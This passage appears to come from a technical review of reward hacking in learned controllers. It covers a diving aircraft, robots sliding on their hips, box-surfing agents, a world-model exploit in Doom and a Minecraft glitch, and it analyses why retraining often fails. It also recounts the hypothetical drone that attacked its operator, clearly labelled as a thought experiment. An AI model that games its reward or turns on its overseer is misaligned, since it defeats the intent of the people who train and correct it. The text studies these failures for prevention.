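The Texas A&M results do not show whether the altitude penalty still had an effect once the final commands were in use. Lehman and colleagues attribute the final improvement to a combination of a better vehicle model, the flight controller, fewer and slower commands, and a revised reward. They mostly introduced these changes one after another and kept the earlier ones in place. The paper does not report a run with the final commands and the original reward for comparison.

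Some of the individual comparisons also change more than one thing at once. The increase from 400 to 1,350 steps compares the original agents with selected agents that used the flight controller. The example flight for that stage also included extra penalties, so part of the gain may come from the reward. The 49-fold figure reflects the single command and the slower rate together, and the paper shows one flight with the single command alone.

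The slower rate alone changes several things. It reduces the number of decisions and makes exploration more effective, because random commands that change 100 times a second largely cancel out before the aircraft can respond, while a random bank angle held for half a second starts a turn. It also changes how far into the future rewards count in training, unless someone adjusts the discount factor to compensate.

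The paper does not give the discount factor, but the default is 0.99 in Stable Baselines, the software library the team used for its algorithms. With that value and 100 commands a second, a four-second flight would collect about 98% of the discounted return from flying forever at the same reward per step, so the policy would have had almost nothing to gain from staying in the air longer. At two commands a second, the first four seconds would account for only about 8% of that return.

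The circle described above would keep the object near the centre of the picture indefinitely, so diving earned little, if any, more image reward than an established orbit. But the aircraft started each episode in a random position and would usually have needed many seconds of manoeuvring to reach such a circle, probably with the object off-centre for part of that time. A policy that optimises reward only about one second ahead would not give up reward early on to reach the circle. On this account, the dive resulted less from the image formula than from the short horizon, which made diving the better choice from most starting positions.

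Alternatively, the orbit may have had the higher return, but training never found it. Knox and colleagues' comparison of returns would help decide between these explanations. Lehman and colleagues did not report the return of an orbit flown by hand or by a conventional autopilot, although it would have been easy to compute.

A steep dive takes the aircraft well outside the conditions for which the Anaconda model is accurate, so it is uncertain how steeply a real aircraft would dive and how well the dive would score. The loophole itself does not depend on faulty physics, because a real aircraft can certainly dive at an object with its camera trained on it. All the results come from simulation, and the team left flight tests for later.

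In their 2023 abstract, as McQuinn reproduces it, the team concludes that Soft Actor-Critic can track a ground object with no restriction on its states and actions, as long as the environment is "properly posed". This seems more optimistic than the experiments support. In the same abstract, the team lists a simpler action space among the changes that led to stable tracking, and in the conference paper the long flights came only after they had cut the policy's commands from four to one.

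### A winged robot that stood on its wing tips

A robot in Gothenburg learned an unintended way to gain height and later stopped using it, with no change to its reward. Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin (2002) presented the robot at a conference on evolutionary computation in *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution*, and Sample (2002) described it for New Scientist in *Winged robot learns to fly*.

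The robot had metre-long wings of balsa wood and plastic film, with small motors that could move them up and down, forwards and backwards, or twist them. Two vertical rods kept it upright but let it slide up and down, and an elastic band supported it at the start of each test. A detector measured how much lift each set of movements produced.

The method was evolution, not the policy-gradient training described earlier. A computer sent the robot 20 random instructions a second, each of which either moved the wings slightly or did nothing. The program, which had no information about flapping, kept the sequences that produced the most lift, then paired them and swapped instructions between them to make a new generation.

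At first the robot only twitched. Then it began to gain height, and one of its early methods was to stand on its wing tips. The detector registered a gain in height because the body had gone up, but the robot was not flying. After three hours of evolution, the robot was flapping. It turned its wings through 90 degrees, raised them edge-on, twisted them flat again and pushed down.

A fault in the score rewarded standing on the wing tips, because the detector could not distinguish a body held up by air from one propped on the floor. The fault was harmless in the long run because flapping evidently scored better and random variation was enough to discover it. Standing can raise the body only by about the length of a wing, and it leaves nothing further to improve. The researchers might have concluded that they needed a new score if they had stopped after the first hour or two.

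This account of one robot is not a good reason to expect other controllers to abandon their shortcuts, since nothing in the method guaranteed that the search would do so. The robot also never took off. Peter Bentley, who worked on evolutionary computing at University College London, told Sample that the motors would never be strong enough. Because the score rewarded lift, evolution could keep improving the robot's flapping even though it could not fly.

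### A braking force that counted as zero

Unlike the wing-tip stance, which worked in the real world, a well-known case from the 1990s worked only in a computer simulation. Robert Feldt, a Swedish software researcher, evolved control programs for an arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft by braking a cable that the aircraft catches. A good program had to stop the aircraft without putting too much force on it.

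Some of the evolved programs scored almost perfectly by braking extremely hard. The force was too large for the simulator to store, so the calculation overflowed and recorded a force close to zero. On a real runway, the same command would have torn the aircraft apart. This was a simulator exploit, because the scoring was reasonable and the error was in the simulation's arithmetic.

### Dogfights

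Whether a manoeuvre counts as unintended can depend on what the controller is for. In August 2020 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which learned controllers fought each other with guns in simulated F-16s. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It relied heavily on firing at its opponent head-on, which US training rules forbid pilots to do because of the risk of a collision.

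The simulated contest did not impose that rule. The head-on attack was a legitimate discovery if the purpose was to find the controller that wins most fights. But if the purpose was to produce a training partner for human pilots, or an aircraft that its own side would want to fly beside, the attack was an unintended behaviour, and the scoring had left out something every pilot learns. The 5–0 result fits both views equally well.

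The designer of a dogfight controller would have to discourage the kind of orbit that the Texas A&M team spent most of its effort trying to obtain. In *ACE*, a Politecnico di Milano thesis on learned air combat, Greco warns that badly structured rewards can produce "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing" instead of an attack. An aircraft that circles at a distance stays out of danger and can keep collecting any reward for staying alive or staying near the opponent.

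The best-known story about a military drone exploiting its reward was a thought experiment. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator when the operator withheld permission. News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. Hamilton then explained that it was hypothetical and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story illustrates a familiar kind of loophole, but it is not evidence that a trained controller has behaved this way.

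### Specifying the whole manoeuvre

Designers can leave less room for unintended behaviour by rewarding a policy for following a complete path. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly loops, barrel rolls and other aerobatic figures in simulation, as part of a planned training aid for jet pilots. For each manoeuvre they used either one recording by a test pilot or an idealised version they constructed. The recording supplies a target at every step for the roll angle, heading, speed and climb or descent angle.

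They converted each difference between target and actual value into an error between 0 and 1:

$$e = |x_{\text{target}} - x|, \qquad e_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

The reward for each quantity was 1 minus this value, and the total reward was a weighted average over the quantities. The formula is most sensitive close to the target. Increasing the error from 0 to 1 unit halves the reward for that quantity, while increasing it from 9 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.01. Training episodes also ended when the aircraft strayed too far from the intended value.

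This reward includes both attitude and heading, so a policy can gain little by flying upside down in the wrong part of a loop or leaving the loop in the wrong direction. Flying inverted is not a fault in itself. A loop includes it, and Yang, Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots*, rewarded a small blimp for holding an inverted pose.

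Cilan and colleagues left the aircraft's position out of the targets because the same manoeuvre traces a different path at a different height or in a different aircraft, and they wanted one definition that would suit them all. They also hid latitude and longitude from the policy so that it would not learn to perform a loop in only one place. A reward that does not depend on position is useful here because the designers do not mind where the loop happens.

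The original targets in this detailed reward described where the aircraft should point and how fast it should go, but not how roughly the policy could work the controls. The aircraft could stay close to its targets even with large changes between consecutive commands, which made it oscillate and vibrate. Cilan and colleagues therefore added four more errors, one each for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. Each measures the difference between the current command and the previous one, as a fraction of the largest possible difference.

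## Unintended gaits and errors in simulated physics

A robot on the ground can move forward by stepping, rolling, sliding or falling, and its simulator must calculate a force at every point of contact. Some unintended gaits appear because the designers never wrote down a rule they took for granted. Others depend on errors in the simulated physics, whether engineers wrote the equations or a neural network learned them from data.

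### Gaits that an unstated rule had excluded

Simulated walking tasks usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. If a robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes, the energy penalties from thrashing lower the return that training credits to the good steps.

Batra and colleagues removed the height rule from a simulated humanoid to see what it would do. Their method, introduced in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), searches for many gaits at once. The designers choose measurements of behaviour, here the fraction of the episode that each foot spends on the ground, and the search keeps the highest-scoring policy it finds for each combination of values. The standard score for this task rewards forward progress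 and stability and penalises energy use.

Batra and colleagues assumed that no policy could move the humanoid forward with zero contact time for both feet. But the humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot's contact time was close to zero. Batra and colleagues described the movement to Dharna and colleagues as "kind of like it's gliding on the ground".

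The height rule was meant to make training efficient, but it had also excluded every gait close to the floor. Without it, the stability term in the reward did not exclude these gaits, perhaps because a robot that is already lying down is unlikely to fall.

The search was for the best policy with almost no foot contact, so it would have kept the slide even if an ordinary walk scored far higher. The result therefore does not show that sliding scores higher than walking.

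The exact form of a height rule can matter too. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tested two rules on a simulated humanoid, one ending the episode when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. If the first distance is measured in a straight line, a humanoid lying at full length would not trigger that rule. The paper describes the humanoid as "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification" because it has so many joints. Its gaits varied considerably between training runs with the same settings.

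A six-legged robot had produced a similar surprise about ten years before the humanoid. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a robot that could keep walking after damage, so they first built a library of gaits in simulation. The objective was to walk as fast as possible. They sorted the gaits by the share of time each of the six feet touched the ground, in steps of 25%, which gives 15,625 combinations. After 40 million simulated trials, the search had filled about 13,000 of them.

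*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes a team that thought it impossible for a six-legged robot to walk with all six feet off the ground. The video of the resulting gait showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement of foot contact ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any contact before the flip did not count.

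The collection lists this gait as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, which seems fair, since the search was for a fast gait without feet and a damaged robot might need one. However, the physical robot's speed is measured by a depth camera on top of its body, and this gait would put the camera underneath. No rule had restricted the six-legged robot's posture, but the team had believed that a robot could not walk without its feet.

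Simulated creatures can also easily score well for speed or height by falling. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and toppled over, and that some somersaulted to travel further. Sims then gave each creature time to settle before scoring began.

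Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot upwards as it fell head first. Neither score accounted for the energy that a tall body has before it moves.

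### Where free energy comes from

Toppling uses real physics, but a simulated robot can also gain energy that no real robot would have. A simulator advances in short time steps. At each step it works out the forces, converts them into accelerations, and uses these to update the speeds and positions. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation of a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, gives the basic equation as

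$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

Here $M$ describes the robot's inertia, $\dot{v}$ represents its accelerations, and $c$ accounts for gravity and the effects of rotation. The term $\tau$ represents the applied forces, including those from the motors, and $f$ represents the contact forces, which are the hardest part to compute. The matrix $J^{\top}$ converts the contact forces into their effects on the joints.

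One simple way to simulate contact is to treat it as a stiff spring that pushes harder the more two bodies overlap. The simulator can only detect the overlap after it has happened. If a foot just above the floor is moving down at 2 metres per second and each time step lasts 10 milliseconds, the foot will be 2 centimetres inside the floor at the end of the next step, ignoring gravity.

The foot has not slowed yet, so it still has its 2 joules of kinetic energy. The compressed spring now holds another 2 joules that no motor supplied, enough to lift the foot about 20 centimetres. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the foot would sink only 2 millimetres and the extra energy would be 0.02 joules.

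The error can also build up. The simplest way to update speeds and positions is Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant throughout a step. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, each step of length $h$ multiplies the total energy by

$$1 + \frac{h^2 k}{m}$$

In the example, this increases the energy by 1% per step with 1-millisecond steps and doubles it with 10-millisecond steps. Better update rules and damping reduce the problem. MuJoCo avoids simple springs because their contact force is calculated without the other forces on a body. This introduces an error at every step and can make the simulation unstable. MuJoCo's own method includes those forces but still lets bodies overlap slightly, as real materials do when they deform.

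Evolved creatures have exploited errors of both kinds. Sims simulated swimmers with Euler's method, and some evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In the formula, the energy grows faster when the mass is low, which may be why small parts worked well.

A later simulator for soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between time steps, the physics engine pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated rapidly across the floor. The designers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose the length of its time steps.

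### Surfing on boxes

A more accurate calculation does not help if the designers have given the robot a physically impossible force. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place.

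After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box, grabbing the box beneath them and riding it to the fort. The researchers had expected no further developments after the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

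A person standing on a box cannot move it by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the box just as hard. In the game, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it was not touching the ground, and nothing received an equal push in the opposite direction. The simulator included this force in $\tau$ and moved the box as the equation of motion required. The fault was in the rule for how agents move, so shorter time steps would not have prevented surfing.

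The hiders found a weakness in how the simulation handled contacts. By pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, they could force it through the wall, where no seeker could use it. An engine that tolerates slight overlap between objects can presumably let an object through a wall if it is pushed hard enough at an awkward angle. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, seekers could also launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

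In an early version, the play area had no boundary, and hiders escaped by running away endlessly behind a wall they carried. The designers corrected this omission by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the area. With surfing, by contrast, the reward described the task well, because a seeker that surfs into a fort does find the hiders.

Exploits can also appear late in training, as surfing did in hide-and-seek. The agents' strategies had apparently been stable for about 270 million episodes before surfing emerged, so a team that stopped training during that time would have had little reason to suspect a flaw in the movement rule.

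### Errors in learned physics

Engineers can train a neural network to predict what will happen next, instead of writing equations. A controller can then practise inside this network, which is called a *world model*. This can take much less computation than running a detailed simulator, and Dharna and colleagues note that the approach is becoming more common.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early experiment with a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. A second predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

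The controller found a way of moving that, in some attempts, stopped the predicted monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. The controller could also read the predictor's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine.

The randomness of the predictions made a large difference. The second network predicted several possible futures with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly it chose among them. At a low temperature of 0.1, it never switched to a future in which a fireball formed, so the controller earned a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time, whatever it did. In the real game, that controller scored worse than a policy that acted at random, which averaged 210. The best score reported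 by then was 820.

A higher temperature made exploits harder to find, because the controller could not rely on any particular prediction. But when the temperature was too high, the predicted game became so difficult that the controller learned nothing.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), another paper on the same work, explains that the controller usually fails in the real game because it visits states unlike those in the model's training data. Optimisation leads it to such states. The return that a model predicts for a policy $\pi$ can be written as

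$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true return and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the model's error. Training maximises the sum, so it favours policies with a large positive error as well as policies that are really good.

For example, suppose that 1,000 policies all have a true return of 100, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The highest predicted return will be about 132 on average. With only 10 policies it would be about 115, because a smaller search is less likely to include a large error.

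Training can do more damage than choosing from a fixed list. Each update moves the policy towards a higher predicted return and may take it further from the data, where nothing keeps the predictions accurate. The policy learns behaviours whose return the model overestimates and avoids those whose return it underestimates, so the underestimates go unnoticed.

The same reasoning applies to hand-written simulators, but engineers can at least inspect the time step and the contact rule. A learned model may be wrong wherever it had little training data. Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment shows how such errors can mislead a controller, but it used a video game, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens with robots.

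### Errors in the rest of the training process

Bora (2026) argues in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that designers should be as suspicious of curriculum gates, evaluation statistics and reference motions as they are of the reward. A curriculum gate is a test that decides when training moves on to something harder, an evaluation statistic summarises how well the robot performs, and a reference motion is a sequence of poses for the robot to copy. Bora trained a simulated 1.91-metre humanoid in four stages on a laptop and found problems with all three, as well as with the reward.

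The reward let the robot creep forward when it was commanded to stand still. Under that command, a robot moving at $v$ metres per second earned $\exp(-v^2/0.5^2)$. This function is almost flat near zero, so the robot lost only 1% of the reward by drifting at 0.05 metres per second, and 15% at 0.2. A small benefit from stepping forward, such as easier balance, could therefore outweigh the loss.

Bora had also removed a penalty on turning the waist, because the penalty came from a robot that turned differently. On rough ground, the waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. The fault did not show in the recorded figures. The twisted robot earned a higher average reward than the corrected version (27.4 compared with 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases compared with 5.3%).

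A robot being trained to lift one leg kept both feet on the floor, yet the training advanced to a larger lift seven times, as fast as its rules allowed. The test for advancing was whether the average error across ten joints, over the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians), but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. If one joint missed its target for about 30% of the motion and the others were perfect, it would have to miss by more than 8 radians, which is over a full turn, to fail the test.

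Bora writes that a gate is "optimised against just as a reward is", because it selects the policies that pass. Every policy tested passed this gate, so it cannot have selected among them. The gate failed to reveal the problem but did not cause it.

The reference motion is a more likely cause. To stand still on one leg, a robot needs its centre of mass above the supporting foot, but in Bora's hand-designed pose the centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side. A robot that copied the pose would fall, and falling carried a large penalty. None of seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration produced a one-legged stance. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 centimetres. The robot could then hold its other foot off the ground for the whole motion just by replaying the corrected poses.

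The evaluation statistics were misleading. During training, measured foot height reached 61–69% of its target, but the policy did not lift the foot at all once Bora turned off the random exploration noise. The noise at the ankle had been strong enough to tip the foot onto its toes, which raised the foot's centre of mass.

The other misleading figure came from a test of how well the robot withstood pushes. Bora reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so they were all at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88%, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over only 50%. When Bora varied the timing and combined four directions, falls among walking robots rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% to 47%. Testing more robots would not have corrected the first result, because they would also have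 been at the same point in their stride.

The creeping and the twisted waist fit the usual meaning of reward hacking. The push test does not, because no policy had learned to exploit it, and it would have been just as misleading for a hand-written controller. Bora's results come from one training run in simulation, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### What happens on a real robot

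Batra and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Bora all worked in simulation, so we have to infer from the causes of the behaviours what their robots would do in the real world. Box surfing would fail at once, because a real agent cannot move itself along without pushing against something. A real wall would stop the ramp, and a real foot cannot gain energy by sinking into the floor between time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber measured this kind of failure in a controller that scored nearly perfectly in the learned model but worse than random in the actual game.

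Behaviour can also depend only partly on simulator errors. In Cully and colleagues' experiments, a physical robot tried gaits from the simulated library until one reached 90% of the best speed still predicted. Even when undamaged, the robot typically needed three attempts, so the gait ranked first in simulation usually fell short. The example of the 1,000 policies suggests why: some gaits rank highest because the simulator overestimates them. The gaits the robot settled on were still about 30% faster than a standard hand-designed one.

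Flaws in the reward are more likely than errors in simulated physics to carry over to a real robot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to find faults in a mobile robot's collision avoidance. The worker earned up to 1 per step for being close to the moving robot and between 100 and 200 for a collision. It often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out.

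The trick would probably work on a factory floor, because the simulated robot used the control code of a real one and a real person can step in and out of a laser scanner's range. It disappeared when the researchers rewarded only the highest risk in each attempt, without changing the physics.

Training on real hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but the reward can still be flawed. The winged robot in Gothenburg, for example, stood on its wing tips in the real world. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell evolved physical circuits that were supposed to generate a steady signal. Some of the circuits instead acted as radio receivers and earned high scores by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

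The hip slide and the twisted waist could plausibly carry over to real robots too, since real humanoids have hips and can have waists that turn 45 degrees. A real robot's sliding speed would depend on friction, which simulators only approximate. Varying the friction during training, a form of domain randomisation, might make the slide more reliable on real floors. Sliding could also wear through the robot's casing, and holding a joint against its stop could overheat a motor.

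## Why retraining often leaves the behaviour in place

Engineers who find that a controller dives at its target, or slides along on its hips, usually add a penalty and continue training from the existing weights. The penalty may be too small to make the intended behaviour earn more reward than the exploit. Even when the new reward favours the intended behaviour, retraining can fail because the policy never produces that behaviour during training, the critic still reflects the old reward, or the network has become worse at learning. Sometimes the old behaviour disappears but another exploit replaces it.

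### The old behaviour may still earn the most

In the invented example of the dive and the orbit, with a discount factor of 0.99, the dive earned about 88 and the orbit 60. Suppose the engineers now subtract a fixed amount from the reward at every step of the dive:

| Penalty per step of the dive | Return from the dive | Orbit's lead over the dive |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 88 | −28 |
| 0.2 | about 69 | −9 |
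| 0.3 | about 59 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 39 | 21 |

With a penalty of 0.2, an optimiser that works perfectly will go on diving. More training won't help, and neither will a better algorithm.

Before retraining, engineers can check whether a revised reward still favours the unwanted behaviour by comparing returns, as Knox and colleagues recommend. They need recordings of the unwanted behaviour and a few examples of the intended one, which can come from a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a hand-written list of commands. They score both with the revised reward, using the discount factor and termination conditions from training. If the unwanted behaviour still scores higher, the reward needs further revision.

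Both flights should start from the same position, and the comparison should be repeated from several positions, since the dive in the example scores higher than the orbit only from high enough up. Adding the policy's random noise to the demonstration also helps, because the policy is trained with that noise. An orbit that scores well when an autopilot flies it smoothly may score badly when noise keeps knocking the aircraft out of the turn.

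### A policy learns only from what it tries

Suppose the new reward does rank the behaviours correctly. As a crude model, imagine that the policy makes one choice at the start of each flight. It picks the intended mode with probability $p$ and the old mode otherwise, and the intended mode's return is higher by $D$. The network outputs a number $z$, called a logit, and converts it into the probability

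$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the old mode earns $G_{\text{old}}$, the expected return is $J = G_{\text{old}} + pD$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the gradient that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,D$$

This is $0.25D$ when the policy picks the two modes equally often, but only about $0.001D$ when $p$ is 0.001. A flight in the intended mode pushes the policy strongly in the right direction, but such flights are rare.

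To see how long the change takes, treat training as a continuous process in which $z$ moves at a speed equal to the gradient. This idealisation is known as gradient flow. The probability then grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2D$, and the time it needs to rise from $p_0$ to one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

| Starting probability of the intended mode | Time to reach 0.5 |
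|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 13/D |
| 0.01 | about 108/D |
| 0.001 | about 1,013/D |

Once the intended mode is rare, making it ten times rarer makes the wait roughly ten times longer. The wait also depends on the size of the intended mode's lead. In the dive example, a penalty of 0.3 per step puts the orbit ahead by only about 1, while a penalty of 0.5 puts it ahead by about 21, which shortens the wait by a factor of 19. A penalty that only just reverses the ranking is technically correct but may have no noticeable effect.

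In this model, catching the problem early also shortens retraining. Under the faulty reward, $D$ was negative, so the same equation pushed $p$ down. If $D$ had the same magnitude then as it has now, $p$ takes exactly as long to climb back to one half as it took to fall from one half.

These times depend on the update rule. Some algorithms, including TRPO, rescale the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. Perfect rescaling would make the difference between the two extreme cases in the table much smaller, with times of about 2.2/D and 6.9/D. But an algorithm has to estimate the gradient from actual flights. At $p = 0.001$, a batch of 500 flights has a 61% chance of containing no example of the intended mode, and rescaling cannot make up for that missing data.

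The probability that the policy produces the intended manoeuvre can easily be far below 0.001. If the manoeuvre needs 20 unusual commands in a row, and the policy gives each a 50% chance, the sequence comes up about once in a million attempts.

A Minecraft agent shows how much the starting probabilities can matter. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The game has a glitch that makes an item appear in the inventory without being made if a player clicks it in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment. The phantom item is useless, but the reward function counted it.

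An agent that started from the general imitation model learned to collect phantom items. It never learned to make a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools, because that requires a real crafting table. A second agent started from a model that specialised in the first few minutes of play, when people nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools. It did not learn to collect phantom items, although the game and the reward were the same.

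The researchers offer a hypothesis that fits the two-mode model. Real crafting leads to better items and a higher total return, so $D$ favours it in the long run. The specialised model already crafted properly often enough to learn this. The general model found the glitch first, and each success with the glitch made the proper crafting sequence less likely.

### Crossing a region that scores badly

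In the two-mode model, the policy can jump straight from one behaviour to the other. A real policy usually changes by small amounts, and the behaviours in between may be worse than either. A humanoid that slides on its hips would have to get up before it could walk, and when it is halfway up it mostly falls over. Any small change towards standing lowers the return, so the gradient moves the policy back towards sliding, even if walking would earn far more.

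Random noise can carry a policy across such a gap only if the noise is large enough. If the intended gait needs a hip angle 0.5 radians from the current average, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 radians reaches that far about once in 44 draws. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it does so about once in 3.5 million, and a gait needs many such draws in succession. Noise typically shrinks during training, so a policy becomes less likely to leave the slide the longer it trains.

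*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a simulated cheetah that seems to have got stuck in this way. The cheetah has two legs, can move only forwards or backwards, and earns reward for its speed. In one training run, it ended up shuffling along on its back with its feet in the air.

Irpan guesses that the policy, while moving at random, found that falling forwards earned more than standing still, and so learned to fall forwards every time. It then found that a sudden burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more, and learned to do that every time. The backflip left it upside down, and learning to move along on its back was easier than learning to right itself and run. In this account, each behaviour determined which states the policy would see next, and therefore what it could learn next.

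In a second example from Irpan's essay, a jointed arm was supposed to reach for a point. The controller's initial random weights happened to produce extreme forces, so the arm spun at high speed. To do anything else, it would have needed several well-chosen random actions in a row to stop the spin, and that sequence never occurred in that run.

Irpan does not count these cases as reward hacking, because running properly would have scored higher. He considers poor local optima much more common than reward hacking, though he bases this on experience, not a count. The account of how the cheetah learned its behaviour is also inferred from the final result, since nobody recorded the steps.

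An obvious penalty, such as subtracting a fixed amount whenever the cheetah is upside down, might fail because every way of lying on its back would lose the same amount. The reward wouldn't change until the cheetah was nearly upright, so the policy would have no signal showing it how to turn over.

### Critics and stored flights that describe the old behaviour

Actor-critic methods add another delay, because the policy learns from the critic's value estimates, which still reflect the old reward function just after it is changed.

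A new penalty for hitting the ground first lowers the critic's rating of the last moment before the crash. In the simplest methods, each update uses information from only one step ahead, so the lower rating spreads back through the dive one step at a time. The rating of the start of the dive, when the aircraft could still turn away, changes last.

The replay buffer can slow this down, because each existing entry includes the reward from the old formula. If a full buffer holds a million steps and drops the oldest first, 90% of the critic's training data still has the old reward after 100,000 new steps. Engineers can recalculate the stored rewards if the entries contain every quantity in the new formula. Even then, if the buffer holds thousands of dives and no orbits, the critic's rating of an orbit remains a guess based on very different flights.

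Work on detecting exploits as they form shows how closely a policy depends on its critic. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that screens each suspicious experience before it enters the buffer. The method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It discards the experience if the agent's current critic and reward model give a lower score to the policy trained with it.

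They also tried a check that needed less computation, which compared the policy before and after a single update. It did not reliably prevent exploits, because the policy changed only once the critic had started to rate the exploit highly, and by then the critic could no longer serve as an independent test. Unlearning should lag in the same way, with the old behaviour persisting until the critic gives it low ratings, although the experiments did not test this.

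The method works only if the critic's initial ratings are sensible. In one small grid world, 300 steps of training without access to the exploit were enough to prevent it in all ten runs. Without that training, the agents exploited the reward just as ordinary agents did. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated critic can "entrench bad preferences". An engineer who corrects a reward but keeps the old critic is starting with a badly calibrated critic.

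They found that giving the suspicious experiences a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The penalties did discourage the exploit, but they also discouraged it in the temporary copies, so the screening method had less to detect. The result therefore does not show that penalties are a poor way to remove an exploit.

### Networks that have become worse at learning

A network can also fail to learn from good data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used Soft Actor-Critic to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they let it collect 100 data points, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the robot had still not recovered. They called this tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*.

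They acknowledge that nobody would train a robot that way in practice, but they found a similar problem with nine updates per step, which someone might well choose to save data. The agent performed badly. They then gave everything it had recorded to a new agent with random weights, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The recordings therefore contained what an agent needed to learn the task, but the first agent's networks could no longer make use of them.

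The bias did not appear in every task. A simulated cheetah learned to run reliably even with 32 updates per step, but periodically resetting the networks of a hopping robot and a humanoid improved their performance.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied how networks lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning new things, over much longer training. They trained a simulated ant to walk with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that discourages large policy changes in any one update. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to adapt its gait. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

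The ant failed even when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, almost never responding to any input, and the weights had grown steadily. Keeping the weights small, or continually replacing little-used units with new ones, largely prevented the collapse.

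Both papers show that extra training can leave a network less able to respond to a correction to the reward formula. However, both kept the formula fixed, so they don't directly show what happens when someone corrects it.

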